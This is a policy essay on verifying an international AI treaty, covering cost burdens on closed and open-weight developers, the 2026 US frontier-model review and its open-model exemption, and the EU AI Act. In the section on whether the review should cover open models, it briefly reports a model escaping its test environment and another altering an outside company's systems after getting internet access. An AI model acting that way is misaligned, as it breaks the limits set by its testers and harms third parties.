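State-backed developers could get gentler treatment. At sites sensitive for national security, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors, though Scher and colleagues concede that this may look unfair. Every member of the governing council, initially the United States and China, would also have to agree to a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Those two countries could therefore block inspections of their own military laboratories, while countries outside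 the council, such as Japan and France, could not.

The rules would burden small developers most, relative to what they spend on training. Sixteen H100s can reach 10^22 operations in about a week. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each, the run costs about $8,400. Flying in one American and one Chinese inspector could easily cost more than that.

### Neutral between developers but not between countries

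Governments sign treaties, so the total loss for each country may matter more than the loss for each type of developer. If a rule hurts one American lab and spares another, the US government can compensate the first lab or overrule it. It has neither option when a rule mainly hurts American labs and spares Chinese ones.

The same rule could burden American and Chinese developers unequally because the two countries lead in different kinds of model. The strongest closed models are American, and Chinese developers have built most of the popular open-weight ones. A ban on publishing the weights of highly capable models would apply to every country but would mostly constrain Chinese companies. A rerun check on every developer's current flagship model would put more American secrets at risk than Chinese ones.

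Suppose the United States has three closed labs and one open-weight releaser, while China has one closed lab and three releasers. The rerun exposures above were $66 million for a closed lab and $28 million for a releaser. Suppose also that a mandatory delay before publishing weights costs each releaser $40 million in lost business and closed labs nothing.

| Rule | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
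|---|---|---|
| Rerun check | $226 million | $150 million |
| Delay before publishing weights | $40 million | $120 million |
| Both | $266 million | $270 million |

Each rule burdens some countries more than others, but the two together burden them almost equally. Negotiators might do better to balance a package of rules than to look for individual rules that are neutral. These numbers are also invented, and the balance could shift quickly if more developers change roles, as Meta did.

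The MIRI draft has a similar problem with hardware. It would restrict research into better AI chips everywhere, and members would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell each other chipmaking equipment. These terms are the same for both countries, but China's chipmakers are trying to catch up with Nvidia, so the research limits could preserve the American lead, and Washington would keep a veto over China's purchases of equipment. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among their plan's drawbacks, but Chinese negotiators could reasonably object that the plan protects that lead.

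### Ways to even out the burden

One remedy is to set a single standard of proof and let developers meet it by different means. For example, every developer might have to give the Verifier a 90% chance of catching it if it falsified a fifth of its declared training. A closed lab could submit 11 randomly chosen segments for a rerun check, which gives about a 91% chance. A military laboratory that refused to share its data might offer power records and network measurements instead. If the power records had a 60% chance of revealing the lie and the network measurements had a 75% chance, then together they would have

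1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.75) = 0.90

This calculation assumes that the two methods fail independently. A state that could fake the power records might well be able to fake the network data too, and in the worst case the combined chance of detection would be only 75%. Someone would have to decide whether such evidence was equivalent, and the developer's rivals would suspect favouritism. The MIRI draft leaves those decisions largely to its technical body. Publishing the required chance of detection in advance would at least give other countries a standard to hold the body to.

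The same evidence could also come from different companies. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI. One equivalent is a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, which either the developer or the data-centre operator could submit. This would suit a lab that rents its chips and may not know exactly what the building contains. Krawec rates the inventory's feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports.

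Shared funding would help most with the costs that fall heavily on small developers. Under the MIRI draft, the members of the governing council would pay the treaty's regular budget, so a university in Brazil wouldn't have to pay for its inspectors, though it would still lose staff time and perhaps weeks of work. Hibbs mentions that the IAEA might instead divide its costs according to how much verification each state requires. That would be fairer to states with little to inspect, but it would increase the burden on states with the most to inspect.

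Voluntary contributions are a weaker solution. At a 2013 meeting of the IAEA's board, one member warned that relying on them threatened the agency's impartiality and independence. AI inspectors would face the same suspicion if Google or the Chinese government paid for them voluntarily. Money also can't fully make up for a leaked secret, though other benefits could offset some of the loss. Wasil and colleagues point to the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear technology as a reason for states to join. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to chips or models.

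The most direct way to reduce exposure is to give every developer the same protective equipment, such as trusted clusters for rerun checks and sensors that report only what the Verifier needs. If this halved the chance of a leak, the closed lab's exposure in the rerun check would fall from $66 million to $33 million and the open-weight releaser's from $28 million to $14 million. The closed lab's exposure would still be more than twice as large, but the gap would shrink from $38 million to $19 million.

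Giving the equipment to everyone also means that no developer has to ask for extra secrecy, which may make it look as if it has something to hide. Both governments would have to examine the designs before trusting them, and much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Even perfect equipment wouldn't let a developer that releases open weights meet the monitoring duty, so the rule would still have to excuse the developer or forbid the release.

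## When an exemption becomes an easy way to comply

Exempting open-weight developers from monitoring downloaded copies of their models removes a duty nobody could carry out. But an exemption can also remove duties that a developer could have met, and other developers may then try to qualify for it. The evidence on whether they do comes from a US presidential order, press accounts of an unpublished White House framework, European law and an economic model.

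### Three easy paths

A developer can comply with a rule at almost no cost in three situations. Take Moonshot and its Kimi K3 model:

- **Publishing has already met the duty.** If a treaty required developers to give testers their weights, Moonshot would have complied on the day it put K3 online.
- **The duty doesn't apply.** If the treaty exempted open-weight models from testing, Moonshot would comply even if nobody tested K3.
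- **The duty applies, but nobody can check it.** If developers had to declare how many tokens they trained on, Moonshot could give any plausible number.

Only publication gives the Verifier any assurance. Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a forbidden capability, and a test would detect that capability 90% of the time, with no false alarms. If testers download the model and it passes, the chance falls to

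(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the model is exempt, the chance stays at 20%. It also stays there if the developer merely declares the model safe, since a dishonest developer would make the same declaration. A report that every developer is complying could therefore mean very little.

Even publication gives assurance only about the published file, and only after its release. That is too late for a rule meant to give a government time to prepare, like the American one.

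### The American review and its exemption

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

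The order rules out mandatory licensing and doesn't mention open models. The exemption for open models came with the framework, which was final by 3 August, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials presented the framework to leading AI companies the next day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy.

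Accounts differ on which open models are exempt from the review. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, and Xinhua describe an exemption for models made by US companies, while Axios reported only that open models are excluded. The difference may matter little because the review is voluntary. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the review was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as K3.

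For closed labs, the framework includes some protection against leaks. Axios reported that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. The larger part of the burden may be delay. Suppose a lab with Anthropic's annual revenue of $81 billion has a new model that would raise revenue by 5%. A full 30-day delay would cost it

$81 billion × 0.05 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $330 million

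The cost would be lower if the review overlapped with tests the lab was running anyway. An exempt developer would pay nothing.

An exemption from a review is valuable, even when the review is voluntary, if companies feel they have to take part. Ramkumar reported that executives thought it risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns emerged later, and that OpenAI had delayed its latest tools while officials finished the framework.

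The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua also relayed a report that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

The exemption also has a drawback for open developers. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. These companies therefore escaped the review but didn't learn what standard it applies. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations argued that the secrecy puts such developers at a disadvantage and could entrench the largest labs. Semafor also reported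 industry concern that companies the White House hadn't briefed might not volunteer for the review because they knew too little about it.

The secrecy would also be a problem for another country. If a Chinese negotiator could read the exemption, they could at least work out which American models it leaves unchecked.

The legal group Protect Democracy requested the framework's text on 7 August and sued for it the following month. According to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), new models were already going through the review. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to Watson and Rinaldi's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it doesn't appear to have released it since.

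### Should the review cover open models?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that it should. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes roughly this argument:

1. Highly capable models pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use, whether they are open or closed.
2. Publishing the weights is a separate business decision, and it doesn't remove those risks.
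3. So any reason for the government to review closed models is also a reason to review open ones.

As evidence for the first premise, MacCarthy points out that K3 escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

The industry's case appears in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft and signed by more than 200 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibiting open weights, because defenders need models as good as the attackers' and because many independent researchers can find flaws in a public model. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

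MacCarthy and the signatories disagree less than one might expect, since MacCarthy also calls banning open models "a terrible idea" and the signatories' letter, dated 24 July, doesn't discuss the government's review. The main question is whether a 30-day test is one of the "premature restrictions" that the signatories want policymakers to avoid.

The signatories' arguments don't show that open models should be exempt from review. Independent researchers can examine the weights only after release, when the developer can no longer recall them. Closed models may fail unnoticed, which is a good reason to review them but not a reason to exempt open ones. The signatories could reply that a review might lead to a ban, and MacCarthy does want the government to outlaw open models that fail the review.

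One objection to MacCarthy's proposal is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that users can also remove closed models' safeguards, for example through fine-tuning. This understates the difference, because a closed lab can watch for such fine-tuning and close the customer's account. A better reply is that reviewers could test an open model with its safeguards removed, as Tse and colleagues propose.

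Another objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy points out that people have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that US law can reach those companies. A ban, like asking hosts to watch for misuse, would work better for a model as large as K3 than for one that fits on a laptop.

MacCarthy also thinks the exemption wastes leverage over China. If the United States required developers to pass its safety checks for access to the American market, Chinese developers would have more reason to cooperate. That leverage would be stronger over a company that sells access to Americans than over one that mainly gives its weights away.

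### Muse Spark on both sides of the line

Meta's Muse Spark models show how easily a developer can switch from closed to open-weight releases. Meta began offering Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, to developers on 9 July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, a misconfiguration by the testing company, Irregular, let the model reach the internet, and the model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, the day after officials presented the framework. MacCarthy argued that it made no sense for version 1.2 to skip the testing required of 1.1 just because Meta planned to publish the newer version's weights.

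Meta released version 1.2 in August without the weights, then made them available for download on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the size as 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active. At one byte per weight, the model can run on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory in total, so a government that wanted to restrict it could not rely on cloud companies to stop people using it.

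PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta's staff, says Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without the guardrails around Meta's own service. Meta also tested the model under its own framework and concluded that it met the thresholds for release. The announcement mentions no government review, so the public has only Meta's word that the model was safe to publish.

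None of this shows that Meta published the weights to avoid the review. Ramkumar reported that Meta might not have to submit even its closed models, in which case the exemption made no difference. Version 1.2 had also been in use for about two months before Meta published the weights, so any review before its first release would have taken place in August.

The exemption would have helped in August only if a plan to publish was enough to qualify, which is unclear from press accounts of the framework. If a plan is enough, a developer could announce that it will publish a model, skip the review, sell access for a year and then decide not to publish. An exemption that began only on the day of publication would prevent this, and a developer that sold access first would gain little from it.

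PyTorch adds that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. A developer can therefore make several products from one expensive training run and publish only some of them. If reviewers treat each product separately, they could examine one and exempt another built from the same weights.

### Europe withdraws the exemption from the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also exempts open models from some requirements, unless they are classed as the most dangerous. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a free and open-source licence.

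| Duty under the AI Act | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk tests, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

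Part of this exemption covers a duty that publishing the model has already met. A company that builds on an open model can read the architecture and instructions for itself. But publication doesn't reveal where the training data came from, and the Act still applies its duties on copyright and training content to open models.

The European and American exemptions work in nearly opposite ways. The European exemption covers weaker open models but not those that pose systemic risk. The American framework covers only models with state-of-the-art capabilities, so its exemption matters only for open models capable enough that they would otherwise need a review.

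Europe's approach depends on knowing which models are above the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, K3 would reach that after about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 45 trillion for a smaller model, so K3 is very likely above the threshold. Muse Spark Open is harder to place:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4.0 × 10^13

The model would exceed the threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens, and Meta didn't disclose in its announcement how many it used. The European Commission can demand the records, but outsiders can't tell from the published file whether the model should be exempt. An exemption that looks easy to verify may therefore rest on a declaration that outsiders can't check.

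Muse Spark Open may also fail the licence test. Meta says the licence has "limited commercial terms", and Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that the Act denies the exemption to open-source products that companies monetise. The same model could count as open in the US but not in the EU.

Even in Europe, some duties on open models are hard to carry out, such as reporting incidents that happen on other people's computers. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. These measures are better suited to verification, because a regulator can check that each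 was taken.

### Would developers change type to escape checks?

A developer would gain from publishing its weights if the checks cost more than the sales it would lose. Qiu and colleagues modeled this trade-off as a game between a generalist and a specialist. The generalist makes a general-purpose model, as Meta does, and the specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as law or medicine.

Before they start, a regulator sets a threshold, θ, and a penalty, p. The threshold is how open a model must be to earn the exemption, from 0 (nobody outside can use it) to 1 (completely open). The penalty is the generalist's cost of following the rules for closed models, so it plays the same role as the burden of verification.

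The players bargain over how to divide the revenue, then the generalist chooses how open to make the model, and finally the specialist decides how much to improve it. Openness makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve the model, but the generalist gives up sales and gets only an improved reputation in return. The generalist is indifferent between staying closed and opening up when

p = θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁

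Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, α₀ is the model's original performance, and α₁ is its performance after the specialist's work. Revenue equals α₁. ε is the reputational gain and c is the cost of running the model, both per unit of performance. If p is below this value, the generalist stays closed and pays p.

If the specialist adds nothing (α₀ = α₁ = 1) and the generalist keeps all the revenue, then setting ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01 gives p = 1.89θ. If the exemption requires a model to be halfway open (θ = 0.5), the penalty would have to take about 95% of the revenue before opening the model became worthwhile. If the threshold were only 0.1, the penalty would have to take about 19%.

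For a leading closed lab with annual revenue of $81 billion, a delay estimated to cost $330 million would equal about 0.4% of revenue. The lab would be foolish to publish its weights just to escape a review. A start-up whose model earns $10 million a year would face a very different choice if the checks also cost $10 million.

Qiu and colleagues find three main outcomes, depending on the model's performance and the regulator's choices:

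- **Wasted cost.** The generalist stays closed and pays the penalty, so both players lose and nothing becomes more open. If the penalty and threshold are both too high, the generalist doesn't release the model at all.
- **Gains for both.** When the original model is weak, the regulation can push the generalist to open it partly. The specialist then improves it enough to leave both better off.
- **A transfer.** When the original model is stronger, the generalist may open up and lose sales, while the specialist gains and improves the model further.

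In the game, the penalty p does nothing useful if the generalist stays closed. But if p is the cost of a real inspection, the Verifier gets assurance in return. The wasted-cost outcome may then be the best of the three for safety, and the transfer could be the worst, because a strong model would become both public and exempt.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out safety risks and competition between several generalists. Competition could make switching more attractive than their formula implies, because a closed lab that waits 30 days while an exempt rival releases a similar model could lose customers permanently. They also assume the regulator can tell how open a developer is. A developer might find it easier to change its description than its behaviour, and Qiu and colleagues note that critics have accused developers of calling models open-source while concealing essential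 design decisions.

Few real cases are available to test any of this. Muse Spark 1.2 is the clearest example of a model changing category after the American exemption, but no public evidence links the change to the exemption. OpenAI published gpt-oss a year before the framework existed. The evidence of companies avoiding a market is better. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union because of the unpredictable regulatory environment there. But that dispute was largely about data protection, so it is weak evidence about safety checks.

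The formula and the cases suggest that the leading closed labs are unlikely to switch in large numbers. The exemption could more realistically tip the decision for a developer that is already undecided about publishing, or for one that trails the leaders and earns little from sales. Such a developer's model might still be dangerous, since the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

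### Security exemptions are harder to check

States can create a similar loophole by declaring work secret. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US agreement with the IAEA excludes sites of direct national security significance.

One part of an open-weight exemption is easy to confirm, because anyone can see whether the weights are available. The public can also test the model. Under a security exemption, the Verifier has nothing to test, and nobody outside the secret site can confirm that the work inside justifies the exemption.

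A developer with government contracts might also benefit from an exemption. Suppose a lab trains a base model at an exempt military site, then uses it to build a commercial product. Inspectors could test the product, but if they asked how much computation the base model took, the lab could answer that the records were classified. The AI Act's word "exclusively" partly limits this, because a system with civilian users doesn't qualify. A treaty could go further and require full training records for any model that leaves an exempt site. A government that considered those records too sensitive would then have to keep the model at the site.

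China's proposed export rules would grant automatic licences for open-source publication, creating another category that a developer could choose to enter. The company would still have to tell the state what it was publishing, so officials would know that the model existed. The American exemption doesn't appear to require this disclosure.

### Rules for activities instead of developers

Labels would matter less if each duty were attached to something a company does. Özcan and colleagues show why the open label is too broad. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. They propose tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety, so that a developer could publish a low-risk model freely but would have to restrict a more dangerous one.

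A treaty could extend the idea to the whole life of a model:

| Activity | Duty | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training above an agreed amount of computation | Declare the run and keep records | The developer, with chip-hours from its host |
| Giving outsiders access to a highly capable model | Test it first | The developer |
| Publishing the weights | Test it with safeguards removed first | The developer |
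| Running a model for customers | Watch for misuse and report incidents | Whoever runs it |

Under these rules, Meta would have tested Muse Spark 1.2 before offering access in August, and tested it again without its safeguards before publishing the weights in October. Afterwards Meta would monitor only its own service, while Baseten, Together AI and the other companies that offer Muse Spark Open would monitor theirs. Meta would gain nothing by calling itself an open developer, and it wouldn't have to monitor copies on other people's desktops, which would be impossible.

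The extra test before publication would burden open developers more than closed ones at that stage, and supporters of open weights could object that it is a disguised restriction on open models. But the test would be required because nobody can reverse the publication of weights, and it would apply equally to OpenAI when it publishes a model like gpt-oss. Closed labs would have a continuing duty to monitor customers, which open developers would largely avoid. Whether the two burdens balance would depend on how long the test took and whether a small developer had to pay for it.

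A harder problem is choosing the event that triggers a duty. The American review takes place before a developer releases a model to trusted partners, so a model that never leaves the lab may never be reviewed. A closed lab can therefore comply easily by keeping its most capable model for research. Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was one it used only internally. A treaty could cover such models by requiring a test before a lab uses them widely among its own staff, but the testers would then see the lab's most valuable unreleased work.

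The measure of capability is also a problem because the American benchmark is classified. A Chinese developer couldn't check whether its model was above the threshold, and Chinese officials couldn't confirm that American models were below it. A threshold based on computation is easier to publish, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Two governments might do better to agree on public tests and keep only some of the questions secret, so that developers couldn't train for them.

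Activity-based rules would also cover more companies. A treaty that applied only to developers might cover a few dozen, while a duty on everyone who runs a capable model could reach thousands of hosts and businesses. Exempting those below a minimum number of users would spare most of them, but it would also give hosts a reason to split their services into smaller ones. The rule would therefore have to count services under common ownership as one.
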